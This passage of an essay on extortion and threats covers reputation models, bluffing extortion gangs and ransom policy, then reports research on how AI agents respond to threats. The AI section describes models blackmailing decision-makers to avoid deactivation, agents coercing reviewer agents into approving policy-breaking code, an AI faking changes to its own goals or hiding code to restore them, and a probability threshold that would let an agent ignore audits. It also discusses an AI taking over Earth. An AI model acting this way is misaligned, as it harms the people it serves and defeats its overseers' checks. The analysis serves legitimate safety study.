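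*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an agent might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible if it followed an updateless decision theory, which means choosing a policy as if it hadn't yet seen the evidence. Bob doesn't have to ignore the evidence entirely, since he can disregard the sample when deciding whether to pay and still use it when deciding whether to buy protection or call the police. Ana can't use the sample this way, because her credence would stay at zero.

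### How a one-in-a-thousand suspicion can make everyone comply

A threatener who faces many targets can punish one as a demonstration to the rest. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models this with a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one in each town. Entering the market is like defying a threat, and starting a price war is like carrying it out. In terms of threats, the payoffs are as follows, where *b* is between 0 and 1 and *a* is greater than 1.

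| What happens | Target's payoff | Ordinary threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The target complies | 0 | *a* |
| The target defies her and she does nothing | *b* | 0 |
| The target defies her and she carries out the threat | *b* − 1 | −1 |

An ordinary threatener would rather not carry out her threat. The economist Reinhard Selten argued that, if everyone knows this, she can't build a reputation. The last target will defy her because, with nobody left to impress, she won't punish him. The second-last target sees that punishing him wouldn't change what the last one does, so he defies her too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, so they all defy her.

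Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption. Targets now think there is a small chance, *p*, that the threatener is ruthless, meaning she likes carrying out threats and always does. Each target also sees what happened to earlier targets.

The effect is easiest to see with two targets left, *b* at 0.5 and *p* at 30%. An ordinary threatener won't punish the last target, so he will comply only if he thinks she is at least 50% likely to be ruthless. Suppose the first target defies her. If only ruthless threateners punished him, punishment would prove ruthlessness and the last target would comply, so an ordinary threatener would want to punish the first target too. But if ordinary threateners always did so, the last target would learn nothing from the punishment and would defy her anyway. In equilibrium, ordinary threateners punish just often enough to raise the last target's credence to exactly 50%.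 The total chance of punishment must then be 60%, so that the 30% chance of a ruthless threatener makes up half of it. The first target complies because this 60% risk is above his 50% threshold, even though she is only 30% likely to be ruthless.

Every additional target gives an ordinary threatener more to gain from looking ruthless. With *n* targets left, the chance that she acts if the next one defies her works out as:

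**Chance that she acts = *p* / *b*^(*n* − 1), up to a maximum of 1**

Defying her is worth *b* minus this chance, so the target complies when the chance is greater than *b*. That gives the rule:

**Comply when *p* > *b*^*n***

In the next table, *b* is 0.5, the chance that she is ruthless is one in a thousand, and nobody has defied her yet.

| Targets left | Chance that she acts if the next one defies her | Next target's better choice |
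|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Defy |
| 5 | 1.6% | Defy |
| 9 | 25.6% | Defy |
| 10 | 51.2% | Comply |
| 11 or more | 100% | Comply |

With ten targets left, the threshold is 0.5^10, or about 0.00098, just below one in a thousand. Kreps and Wilson remark that at these odds, a target with more than ten stages to go complies because the threatener would surely act, which agrees with the last row. If she starts with 20 targets, the first 11 comply, so she never has to punish them.

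If Ben, who ignores small probabilities, sets his threshold at 1 in 500, he may mistakenly ignore the possibility that the threatener is ruthless. He would then conclude that she has no reason to carry out her threat, and he would defy her, although with 11 targets left she is certain to punish him. He should compare his threshold with the chance that she carries out the threat, which can be a thousand times greater than the chance that she is ruthless.

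Suppose instead that all the targets are like Ana and give ruthlessness no credence, and that everyone knows this. Selten's argument then applies again, and ordinary threateners have no reason to punish anyone. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, targets who have become sure that a threatener is ordinary stay sure even if she later carries out a threat. Targets like Ben wouldn't get the same protection, because each punishment would raise their credence in ruthlessness and might lift it over the threshold. Targets who ignore the evidence as well as the small probability give an ordinary threatener no reason to punish them as a demonstration, but a ruthless one will still punish everybody who defies her.

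Kreps and Wilson admit that a single failure to act destroys a reputation in their model, and that this fragility makes the reputation more valuable. They also suspect that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing what the players are slightly unsure about. So although the model shows how a tiny suspicion *could* control what everyone does, Bob can't use it to tell whether his own suspicion would have that effect.

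### When targets have reputations too

A target who meets the same threatener repeatedly can also try to look ruthless. Kreps and Wilson consider targets who would rather suffer the punishment than comply. If the threatener thinks the target may be one of these, the target has a reason to keep defying her in the hope that she gives up. Both may then keep losing for a long time, each hoping the other will stop first.

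Let *q* be the threatener's credence that Bob would never comply. In a continuous version of the contest, they are evenly matched when:

***q* = *p*^*c*, where *c* = *b* / ((1 − *b*) × *a*)**

If *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 2, *q* must equal the square root of *p*. A threatener with a 1% chance of being ruthless is then evenly matched with a target who has a 10% chance of being the kind who never complies. Bob may give in at the start if his reputation is weaker than that, and an ordinary threatener may give in if it is stronger. He needs the stronger reputation because the threatener gains twice as much from his compliance as she loses by punishing him, whereas he gains only as much from getting his way as he loses from being punished.

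None of this helps someone who expects only one threat in his life. Kreps and Wilson found that a target who is threatened only once has little reason to pretend he would refuse, so he usually complies if that suits him. Governments, police forces and large companies have more to gain from a reputation for refusing.

### A gang with a borrowed reputation

In Kreps and Wilson's model, every target can see what happened to the others. Companies that receive extortion emails often can't, so a newcomer may be able to use somebody else's reputation. *Empty DDoS Threats* (Prince, 2016) describes such a case. Prince runs Cloudflare, which protects websites from denial-of-service attacks. In these attacks, an attacker floods a site with traffic until it stops working.

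From March 2016, more than 100 of Cloudflare's existing and prospective customers reported emails from a group calling itself the Armada Collective. The group demanded between 10 and 50 bitcoins, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000, and gave a date when it would attack if the victim didn't pay. In one email, it said the price would double if the victim missed the deadline and rise by another 10 bitcoins for each day of the attack. It also told victims to search for its name online.

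An earlier group with that name had attacked companies that didn't pay. It went quiet in November 2015, and police arrested suspected members of a related gang in January 2016. Prince could not find any attacks by the new group, although nearly all the victims he knew of had refused to pay. Other companies that sell protection hadn't seen any either. But an analyst at Chainalysis, a firm that traces bitcoin payments, concluded that victims had sent the group more than $100,000. At the prices in the emails, five victims could have paid that much, or about 22 if each paid the lowest price.

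These few payments were enough to make the scheme profitable, even though nearly all the companies Prince knew about refused to pay. If each email costs $1 to send and asks for $4,600, a bluffer breaks even when one recipient in 4,600 pays.

Prince's finding also can't show that the risk was near zero. If the group attacked a random 3% of the companies that refused to pay, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 100 such companies was attacked. At a 3% risk, a shop that stood to lose more than about $153,000 from an attack would have saved money on average by paying $4,600, if paying removed the risk.

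But paying almost certainly didn't change the chance of an attack. The group asked several victims to send the same amount to the same bitcoin address during the same period, and because the payments were anonymous, it couldn't tell who had paid. A company that noticed this could have refused even if it believed the group would attack. This seems a much stronger reason to refuse than the lack of earlier attacks, but a victim could find it only by comparing emails with other victims.

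The group borrowed a name and also claimed greater power. According to Prince, the original attackers claimed they could send 500 gigabits of traffic per second, but nobody saw more than 60. He suggests that the imitators doubled the claim to more than 1,000 because Cloudflare had stopped the earlier attacks. He may be wrong, because US-CERT's *The Armada Collective* (2015), a notice by the American government's computer emergency team, had already recorded a claim of more than 1,000 the previous December.

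Prince hoped that his article would appear when victims searched for the name. Four days after it came out, Cloudflare reported the same kind of empty threat under the name of another group, Lizard Squad. Anyone can use a known group's name and easily switch to another, so a company does better to ask what the sender has proved than to look up the name.

But ignoring every such email would be a mistake. Prince warned that several other groups did attack companies that refused to pay, and SecurityWeek noted that launching an attack was relatively easy. Cloudflare sells protection against attacks, so it had a commercial interest in telling victims not to pay, although that gave it no obvious reason to call the threats empty.

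### Two cities and one email

Late on 14 December 2015, the president of the Los Angeles school board received an email threatening an attack on schools with explosives and guns. Officials in New York received a nearly identical one. According to WNYC's *NYPD Deems Threat That Closed LA Schools a Hoax* (2015), the writer of the New York email claimed to be a bullied student who, with 138 comrades, would use bombs, nerve gas and machine guns to massacre the students at every school in the city.

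Los Angeles closed all its schools the next day, while New York kept its schools open. Like Bob, the officials had to decide how to respond to a frightening claim with little evidence behind it. Unlike extortion, the threat apparently came with no demand, so closing the schools was a precaution rather than compliance.

New York's reasons appear in a transcript from the New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor de Blasio and Commissioner Bratton Hold Media Availability* (2015). The email was generic and had gone to several cities at once. Police Commissioner William Bratton found it incredible that a jihadist would write "Allah" without a capital letter. Mayor Bill de Blasio called the threat outlandish and warned against overreacting.

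The misspellings were weak evidence of a hoax, because anybody can misspell a word and an attacker could do so on purpose. Sending the same email to many cities was stronger evidence, because it takes a hoaxer no extra effort, whereas a real attacker would need many people in each city.

The Los Angeles officials didn't believe the whole story either. Szymanski (2016), in *Analysis of last year's school shutdown shows need for better computers, communication*, summarises a report by the district's police chief, who wrote that the threat as a whole "appeared unlikely". But the officials worried that a single attacker might be planning to strike one school at random, and one person with a gun is harder to dismiss as far-fetched than nerve gas and 138 comrades. Only 13 days earlier, two attackers had killed 14 people in nearby San Bernardino.

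Whether their decision was worth the money depends on which attack they hoped to prevent. ABC7's *LAUSD schools lose $29M, reopen under increased security after threat* (2015) reported that the closure cost the district $29 million in state funding. If we value a life at $10 million, as Bob does, the closure was worth that much if it saved at least three lives on average. It would have done so if the chance of an attack as deadly as the one in San Bernardino was above about one in five, or if the chance of a massacre of all 640,000 students was at least one in 220,000.

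By this arithmetic, the closure is hard to justify by the danger that worried the officials, since they thought an attack unlikely. But $29 million is only a rough measure of the cost. The state could have reimbursed the district, and the figure leaves out parents' lost work and the 2,700 officers who searched the schools. Closing for a single day would also have saved lives only if the search found a weapon or the attacker didn't wait for schools to reopen.

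The superintendent, Ramon Cortines, gave a simpler reason, telling CBS News that he wouldn't take a chance with a student's life. Taken literally, that rule would close the schools every day, because there is always some chance of an attack. Police Chief Charlie Beck made a better point when he told the Los Angeles Times that nobody gets to repeat such a decision if it turns out to be wrong. Officials have reason to be cautious when a loss would be irreversible, but they still have to consider how likely it is.

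Bratton criticised the closure partly because he believed the school district might not have consulted the police. According to Szymanski's timeline, the district's police chief called the city police within half an hour of the email's arrival, and they contacted the FBI 13 minutes later. By 2:30 a.m., investigators had traced the email to an address overseas, and the FBI's cyber unit thought it lacked credibility. Cortines made the final decision just before 5 a.m., shortly before the first staff would leave for work. He had less time than the officials in New York, and he may not have known that other cities had received the email.

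No attack happened in Los Angeles or New York, but that doesn't show which city was right. Even if the chance of an attack had been one in five, the most likely outcome would still have been no attack. Blad (2016), in *Los Angeles and New York Districts Choose Different Responses to Threats*, reports that Houston and Miami later received similar threats and stayed open, while some smaller districts closed.

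In January 2016, New York received another email, which officials attributed to the same person or group as the earlier threat, according to DNAinfo (2016). John Miller, the police department's head of intelligence, said as little as possible about it because attention would encourage the sender and others. That is a sensible policy against people who want a reaction. But Los Angeles, which had closed its schools over the earlier threat, told New York that it hadn't received the new email. One case proves very little, but if the sender were choosing cities by how strongly they had reacted, we would expect Los Angeles to have received the email rather than New York.

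### Do governments that refuse ransoms protect their citizens?

Kidnapping provides more data, because governments have followed different policies for decades. According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), the general American policy began with a remark by the president. Terrorists in Sudan were holding two American officials and a Belgian, and when a reporter asked about their demands, the president said the government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard this on the news and killed the three hostages within hours.

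The strongest evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The study divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and counted kidnappings over time. Its statistical model allowed for abrupt changes in the average rate of kidnapping, to separate these from the effect of concessions. Terrorists' successes in negotiations led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26% and 57% more over the longer period of 1978–2013.

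A later study, *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019), examined 1,435 hostage incidents in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005, all with clear demands. It also found a link between successful negotiations and later terrorism, but the link was not proportional, so going from no concessions to a few may have a different effect from going from many to more. Its data predate the ISIS kidnappings that shaped much of the recent debate.

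RAND's researchers have doubted for decades that refusing kidnappers' demands deters kidnapping. A 1970s study found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and later kidnappings. A more recent RAND review, covering 45 years, found that newer research also cast doubt on deterrence, though one study suggested that refusal does deter. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. By its count, kidnappers had taken 225 Americans and 137 Britons since 2001, whose governments refuse to pay, compared with 148 Italians and 143 French people.

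These totals are weak evidence by themselves, because they don't allow for how many people from each country were travelling or working in dangerous places. Todd Sandler, one of the authors of the 2016 paper, expects Americans to be the main target whatever their government does. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), he argues that there would have been even more kidnappings of Americans if the government had paid. (That article counts only 84 American victims since 2001, so the two counts must define a victim differently.)

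The two sides may both be right, because they measure different things. Brandt and his colleagues study whether kidnappings increase after kidnappers succeed, while RAND and New America study whether a country's own policy protects its citizens. Suppose kidnappers in a war zone seize any foreigner they can find and learn the victim's nationality afterwards. Every ransom would make kidnapping more attractive, but citizens of countries that refuse to pay would be in as much danger as other foreigners. New America supports this explanation by attributing most kidnappings to instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen, not to kidnappers choosing victims by nationality.

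In that case, a government that refuses suffers the harm itself but shares the benefit with every other country. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares measures against extortion to a public good, which everyone wants but would rather others provided. One government's refusal may achieve little unless most of the others refuse too.

Refusing to pay ransoms can do hostages great harm. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that jihadist groups freed eight out of ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. To combine these figures with the largest increase that Brandt and his colleagues found for 2001–2013, suppose refusing leads to 100 kidnappings and paying leads to 187.

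| Policy | Kidnappings | Share of hostages freed | Hostages not freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 25% | 75 |
| Pay | 187 | 80% | about 37 |

On these figures, paying leads to far more kidnappings but only half as many hostages who never go free. Refusing would do better on that measure only if paying multiplied kidnappings by at least 3.75. This comparison is crude, because kidnappers may treat Americans worse for reasons unrelated to ransom, and the increase Brandt and his colleagues found isn't the effect of one country changing its policy. The comparison also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. New America estimates that ransoms provided no more than 4% of ISIS's income in 2014, but a smaller group might depend on them.

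Refusal also deters only people who need the target to comply. RAND's study in the 1970s found that kidnappers gained publicity, spread alarm and threw governments into crisis even when nobody met their demands. If a kidnapper values the publicity enough to justify the effort and risk, he has reason to go ahead even if no government ever gives in.

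## AI agents facing threats

A small business that lets a language model answer its email must decide in advance how the model will respond to threats. A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue or answer a message. An AI agent built on one can also act on someone's behalf, for example by paying an invoice. Such an agent faces the same choices as Bob, but someone else decided how it would respond, and anyone with access to the same model can find out what it will probably do.

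### How language models respond

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) introduces 101 scenarios in which a language model advises a person who is being threatened. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its online directory. The model has to say whether he should give in.

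In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. For example, someone might threaten to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas unless a business suspends its advertising campaign. The researchers suspect that the models learned this behavior from ordinary writing, where people seldom make pointless threats. Someone who threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread probably has some reason to think the target would mind.

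These are informal observations, so they show that such failures occur but not how common they are. Giving in to the pizza threat is a worse mistake than paying Pascal's mugger. The pizzas do the target no harm, so giving in would be unjustified even if the target were certain the threat would be carried out.

For the main experiments, the researchers told the models to maximise expected utility, ignore silly or incredible threats, and give in to highly effective ones, so the later results describe models given those instructions. The models were also old by the time the paper came out in April 2026. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2024 or earlier.

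*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini as reviewers. In three of the paper's settings, another AI agent asked the reviewer to approve something that broke a written policy, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told some of the requesting agents to use coercion and gave them tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or put a named person at risk. The reviewer saw system alerts when an agent used these tools, so it had good reason to believe the threats.

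| What the researchers told the requesting agent to use | Average rise in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Deception | 31 |
| Persuasion | 19 |
| Coercion | 6 |

Coercion raised approvals by about 14 points in code review and 9 in a review of research methods, but had no detectable effect in a data-protection review. The average increase of 6 points is hard to interpret because coercing agents could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, and 42% of the coercion runs also contained a false claim. But some models mostly refused to coerce anyone, which lowered the average.

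When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they wrote that it had no bearing on their assessment. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as their reason. Smith and colleagues consider whether the reviewers found the accompanying arguments convincing, or whether the arguments let them yield to the threat without appearing to. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in these settings but won approval in 18% of its runs, the same share as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98%.

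The reviewers had an advantage that Bob's agent would lack. Their job was to compare a request with a policy, and a threat isn't evidence that code is safe. In another setting, two agents with no such policy negotiated a meeting time for their users. Agents told to coerce got the time they wanted in 53.5% of runs, compared with 36.3% for agents told to persuade and 2.7% for agents told to negotiate fairly. Nearly all the other coercion runs ended with no meeting.

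An agent trained to disregard threats can still be deceived. A stranger who learns that the agent ignores "pay me or I will blow up the dam" can write again, posing as an engineer who has found a crack in the dam. Smith and colleagues conclude that an agent's resistance to open pressure is weak evidence of its resistance to lies.

### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

A target who ignores a threat still suffers if the threatener carries it out. A surrogate goal is meant to remove that harm. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care about Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it cares about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is as likely to work. If the agent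 refuses and she burns the $100, Bob loses nothing.

The same idea applies to the button that costs Alice $500 to press and destroys $10,000 of Bob's money. Suppose she threatens to press it unless an agent pays her $1,000, the agent pays 70% of the time, and she always carries out the threat when it doesn't.

| Alice's threat | Chance that the agent pays | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss |
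|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 70% | $550 | $3,700 |
| Burn $500, if the agent cares equally about both | 70% | $550 | $700 |
| Burn $500, if the agent cares less about burned money | 20% | −$200 | $200 |
| Burn $500, if the agent cares more about burned money | 95% | $925 | $950 |

If an agent cares too little about burned money, Alice would lose $200 on average by making a threat, so she would go back to the button. Bob's expected loss would then return to $3,700, even though such an agent seems to save him the most. If an agent cares too much, threats become more profitable than they were before, which could attract people who would otherwise have left Bob alone.

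If the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice gains $550 from either, so she may still threaten to press the button. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to this original threat. If it pays 69% of the time when she threatens to press the button, she expects $535 from that threat and does better by threatening to burn money. However, the agent will then refuse more often than Bob intended when a threatener doesn't know about the surrogate goal.

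Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about burned money. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses this problem for an AI that changes its own goals to influence others. The change helps only if others can at least partly observe it, and the AI would do better if it could fake the change and keep its old goals. It might also hide a virus near its code that later restores the old goals. Others will therefore want evidence that is hard to fake, such as the code itself.

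Miller and colleagues also describe a decoy similar to a surrogate goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet enemies, so it visibly gives itself an intense dislike of green paperclips. Its enemies make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips. The AI therefore gains from the attack by its original standard, whereas Bob only avoids a loss when Alice burns her money.

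### Four ways to build a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues gave each of their 101 scenarios an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat in which the threatener would burn the same amount of money. They tried four methods of making a model respond to both in the same way:

- They described surrogate goals in the model's instructions and told it to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples, so that it would answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
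- They split the task into three steps. The model first checks for a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally answers the rewritten version.
- They used the same three steps, but fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

The model does each of the three steps without seeing its work on the other two. If it knew at the last step that only the threatener's money would burn, it might refuse more readily because its user was in no danger.

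The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the model gave in before and after each change. Fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, the three-step method was a close second, and simple instructions did much worse. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method measurably changed how the models answered ordinary threats. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method gave usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model so often refused to do the rewriting.

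A surrogate goal could also make an agent behave oddly when nobody is threatening anyone. For instance, the agent might waste its user's money campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. To test for this, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat.

| Method | Approximate change in how often the model acts to save the money |
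|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple instructions, with the model writing out its reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple instructions, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Simple instructions also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, but not GPT-4's. Claude's scores apparently fell because it refused more questions. The three-step method therefore seems the best of the four overall. The fine-tuning results come only from GPT-3.5, which the researchers trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32.

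The models could only give in or refuse. A real agent has more options, and it is often unclear how they should carry over to a surrogate threat. If Alice threatens to run negative advertisements, Bob's agent might prepare positive ones, but these would not counter a surrogate threat to burn money. The original threat may also involve a third person whom the surrogate threat wouldn't affect.

More importantly for Bob, a surrogate goal doesn't determine *when* an agent should pay. An agent that would pay a stranger who threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 lives should also pay him when he makes the matching surrogate threat. A surrogate goal also doesn't stop people who want the harm itself, such as somebody with a grudge. It is most useful alongside a policy of refusing threats. The main harm from such a policy falls on refusers whom a threatener has mistaken for payers. If Stormy had threatened only to burn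 her own money, the Donalds she misjudged would have lost nothing by refusing.

### Discarding whatever is less likely than a malfunction

Designers could make an AI agent ignore far-fetched threats by giving it a probability threshold, as Razdan proposes in *Bounding the Long Tail*. He points out that someone who can promise an unlimited reward can make an expected-utility maximiser prefer any act to any other, which amounts to rewriting its goals from outside. He would therefore have an agent discard every outcome that is less probable than a catastrophic failure of its own reasoning, from causes such as faulty hardware, corrupted software or deliberate deception. He suggests that the probability of such a failure might be one in 10 billion or less for a well-designed system.

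Doubts about one's own reasoning usually raise very small probabilities rather than eliminate them. Razdan argues, however, that an agent loses nothing by discarding a threat that is less likely than a malfunction. He reasons that a malfunction would always better explain any apparent evidence for the threat, so "no amount of data" could make the threat the more likely of the two.

By Bayes' rule, an agent that initially considers a malfunction more likely than a threat should continue to do so if a malfunction predicts the evidence at least as well as the threat does. Otherwise, a little evidence can make the threat more likely. If the threat has a prior probability of one in a trillion and a malfunction one in 10 billion, the malfunction starts out 100 times as likely. Evidence that is more than 100 times as likely under the threat as under a malfunction then makes the threat the more likely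 explanation.

Evidence of that strength is easy to find, because a broken machine might report almost anything and is therefore unlikely to produce any particular report. An agent that watches 40 tosses of a fair coin will see a sequence that had about one chance in 1.1 trillion, far below the threshold. A malfunction was no more likely to produce that sequence than any other, so after the tosses the odds favour a real sequence over a malfunction by about 10 billion to one. A malfunction would be the better explanation only if it produced that exact sequence nearly 1% of the time. An agent that believed Razdan's claim would have to conclude that it was broken whenever it watched a coin for long enough.

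His claim is much more plausible for deception. A fraud will try to give Bob's agent the same evidence as a real threatener would, so the evidence may favour neither explanation. But deception is far more common than one in 10 billion. If one message in 100 is an attempt to deceive and the threshold is set at that rate, the agent will ignore a 1 in 200 chance of a house fire. If the threshold doesn't account for deception and stays at one in 10 billion, the agent won't ignore a stranger's threat that it assigns a credence of one in a billion.

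Discarding threats that remain less likely than a malfunction is also a problem. Suppose the evidence leaves an agent 90% confident that it is malfunctioning, 9% confident that the threat is real and 1% confident that it is working properly and the threat is empty. If it is malfunctioning, it can't rely on its calculations to decide what to do. It may as well choose as if it is working properly, in which case the threat is 90% likely to be real.

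Another odd effect of tying the threshold to reliability is that more reliable agents get less protection from threats. An agent that fails once in a million cases ignores a threat with a probability of one in 10 million. If its designers make it 1,000 times more reliable, it can no longer ignore that threat.

Razdan sees a lower threshold as a benefit, because it lets an agent consider rarer possibilities safely. He proposes committees of independent agents, since a majority will seldom fail together. If each member fails in one case in 1,000, a majority of three fails in about one case in 330,000, and a majority of five in about one in 100 million. These figures hold only if the members fail independently. If a tenth of each member's failures come from a flaw they all share, a committee of any size fails in at least one case in 10,000. Copies of a single model would probably share most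 of their flaws.

### Warnings and penalties that a threshold removes

An agent that ignores possibilities below a probability threshold can't tell from the probability alone whether it is discarding a mugger's threat or an engineer's warning. Razdan answers that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than a malfunction, and that specialists can analyse the rest with other thresholds, outside the agent's everyday decisions. The first answer is right if the threshold is one in 10 billion, but a threshold that low excludes few muggers' threats. The second helps only if the warning reaches the specialists. An agent that reads the mail for a dam's operator could discard a report of a crack as too unlikely before any engineer saw it.

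A designer can reduce this danger by building an agent that never sends money in response to an unlikely threat but still forwards the message to a person. Forwarding takes little effort, although it lets threateners reach someone who may be easier to frighten.

A threshold can also stop penalties from keeping an agent honest. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day and its operator's staff can check only 100 of them, so the chance that they will check any given task is 1 in 10,000. If the agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000, it will ignore the checks completely, and the operator can't fix this with a harsher penalty. Staff would have to check at least 1,000 tasks a day for the agent to take the checks into account. The threshold makes the agent very hard to deter for the same reason it protects the agent from muggers who threaten ever larger harms, which is that the agent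 ignores improbable outcomes however bad they are.

A related problem is that an agent that refuses all threats may also ignore warnings of legitimate penalties. If an operator announces that he will shut down any agent that leaks customer data, the agent may count the shutdown as a harm and the announcement as a threat. Its designers would need to make an exception for legitimate penalties, and to define it more clearly than philosophers have managed to distinguish threats from offers.

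*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether the chance of being caught affects what models do. It builds on a 2025 finding by Lynch and colleagues that leading models blackmailed decision-makers in scenarios where the models faced deactivation. The new study added an audit probability of 0, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95% to the models' instructions. Harmful behaviour fell as this probability rose, by 18 to 49 percentage points across three models. The models' written reasoning also focused more on the probability as it increased.

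Models in the study were also told that their behaviour would lead to layoffs in the engineering team, or to the deactivation of other copies of the agent. They generally acknowledged these consequences, but the warnings had no consistent effect on their behaviour.

These models therefore responded more reliably to the probability of an audit than to the harm that others would suffer, whereas the victim of Pascal's mugging lets the size of the harm determine the decision. The comparison is limited because nobody threatened the models with an astronomical loss, and the lowest probability above zero was 5%. That is 500 times the chance of a check in the million-task example, so the results don't show whether a model would respond to a chance of 1 in 10,000, let alone one in a billion.

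### One policy in many copies

The extortionists who called themselves the Armada Collective needed only a few payments among many refusals, because the companies they wrote to decided separately. By contrast, copies of one AI model with the same instructions share a policy. If a message persuades one copy to send $10, it will probably persuade most of the others, so a flaw that costs one user $10 could cost a million users $10 million in total. A threatener with access to the model can also test 1,000 wordings in private and send only the one that works best. If she tried 1,000 wordings on Bob, he would soon call the police.

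Rehearsals can also help an agent that refuses. Being a refuser helped Donald only if Stormy predicted him well. A blackmailer can predict a model much more accurately than a person, because she can run it many times and count how often it refuses. If the model refuses in all 1,000 trials, she can be about 95% confident that it would pay less than 0.3% of the time. She may then decide not to blackmail anyone who uses it. Her predictions will be less accurate if users give their agents private instructions.

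An agent that reads a blackmail letter may be in one of these rehearsals, where refusing harms nobody and may keep the real letter from being sent. Schwarz could dismiss this possibility because he was sure he was real. A language model receives the same text in a rehearsal as in the real case, so it has less reason to be sure.

### Threats from simulators

The same uncertainty also allows a threat that needs no letter. In some distant part of the universe, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could run a billion simulated copies of Bob's agent and give each the same inputs as the real one. The agent would then be unable to tell from its inputs whether it was the real one or one of the copies.

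The agent's credence that it is simulated depends on how to count copies, which is disputed. Suppose that, before counting copies, it thinks there is one chance in a million that a simulator is running a billion copies of it. If a hypothesis doesn't gain credence by containing more copies, the agent's credence that it is simulated stays at about one in a million. If every copy counts equally, the billion copies outweigh the low starting probability by about 1,000 to one, and the agent becomes 99.9% confident that it is simulated. A rule of ignoring threats below a credence threshold doesn't protect the agent in the second case, because it considers the threat nearly certain.

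The simulator could threaten to punish every copy that disobeys. It could also exploit the way designers define the agent's goals. If the designers told the agent to do what the people typing its instructions really want, and the agent concludes that a simulator is producing the keystrokes, it may try to please the simulator. The simulator never has to contact the real agent, because the agent's mistake comes from its own reasoning about what simulators might do. The simulator would prefer to save computation by running no copies, as long as the agent still expects them to exist.

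Yudkowsky advises that designers should probably try to keep any AI short of a fully autonomous superintelligence from thinking about distant superintelligences. Such an AI would never consider the hypothesis, which is different from assigning it zero credence or dropping it because its credence falls below a threshold. The case for ignoring this threat is also unusually strong, because a distant simulator can influence only an AI that thinks about it, whereas a dam can burst whether or not anyone has read the letter. If the simulator expects the AI not to think about it, the simulator gains nothing by running the copies.

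The advice may be hard to follow, since language models learn from text that includes discussions of this idea. It also conflicts with a proposal to use simulations to protect people. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles much of the universe, our descendants should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. An AI that takes over a simulated world but spares its people would receive 10 planets in the real universe, while one that harms them could expect at most a server to run on.

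An AI that takes over the real Earth would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let *s* be its credence that it is, and suppose it values all planets equally. Sparing humanity costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it 10 if its world is simulated, so sparing humanity is worthwhile if:

**10 × *s* > 1 − *s***

This holds when *s* is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The AI must also bind itself to spare humanity before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it investigates first, it loses the reward.

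Matolcsi was replying to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, who doubts that such schemes would work. Soares thinks the outcome on Earth may already be close to settled. If humanity's success would take 75 lucky coincidences, each with a 50% chance, then it succeeds in only about one possible future in 4 × 10^22. The successful civilisations could then hardly secure a single star for the others. Matolcsi doesn't believe the chance is so small. He adds that the calculation could start from the world of 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled.

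They also disagree about whether an advanced AI would give in to threats. An AI benefits from being known to refuse threats, and such an AI should give in only if the threatener would carry out the threat even after learning that it wouldn't work. People who would punish simulated AIs because the punishment *might* work don't meet that condition. Matolcsi accepts that a clever AI might refuse threats, and he thinks torturing simulated AIs would be morally wrong. But he regards his own proposal as an offer rather than a threat, because most of the simulated AIs would probably be glad to have been created.

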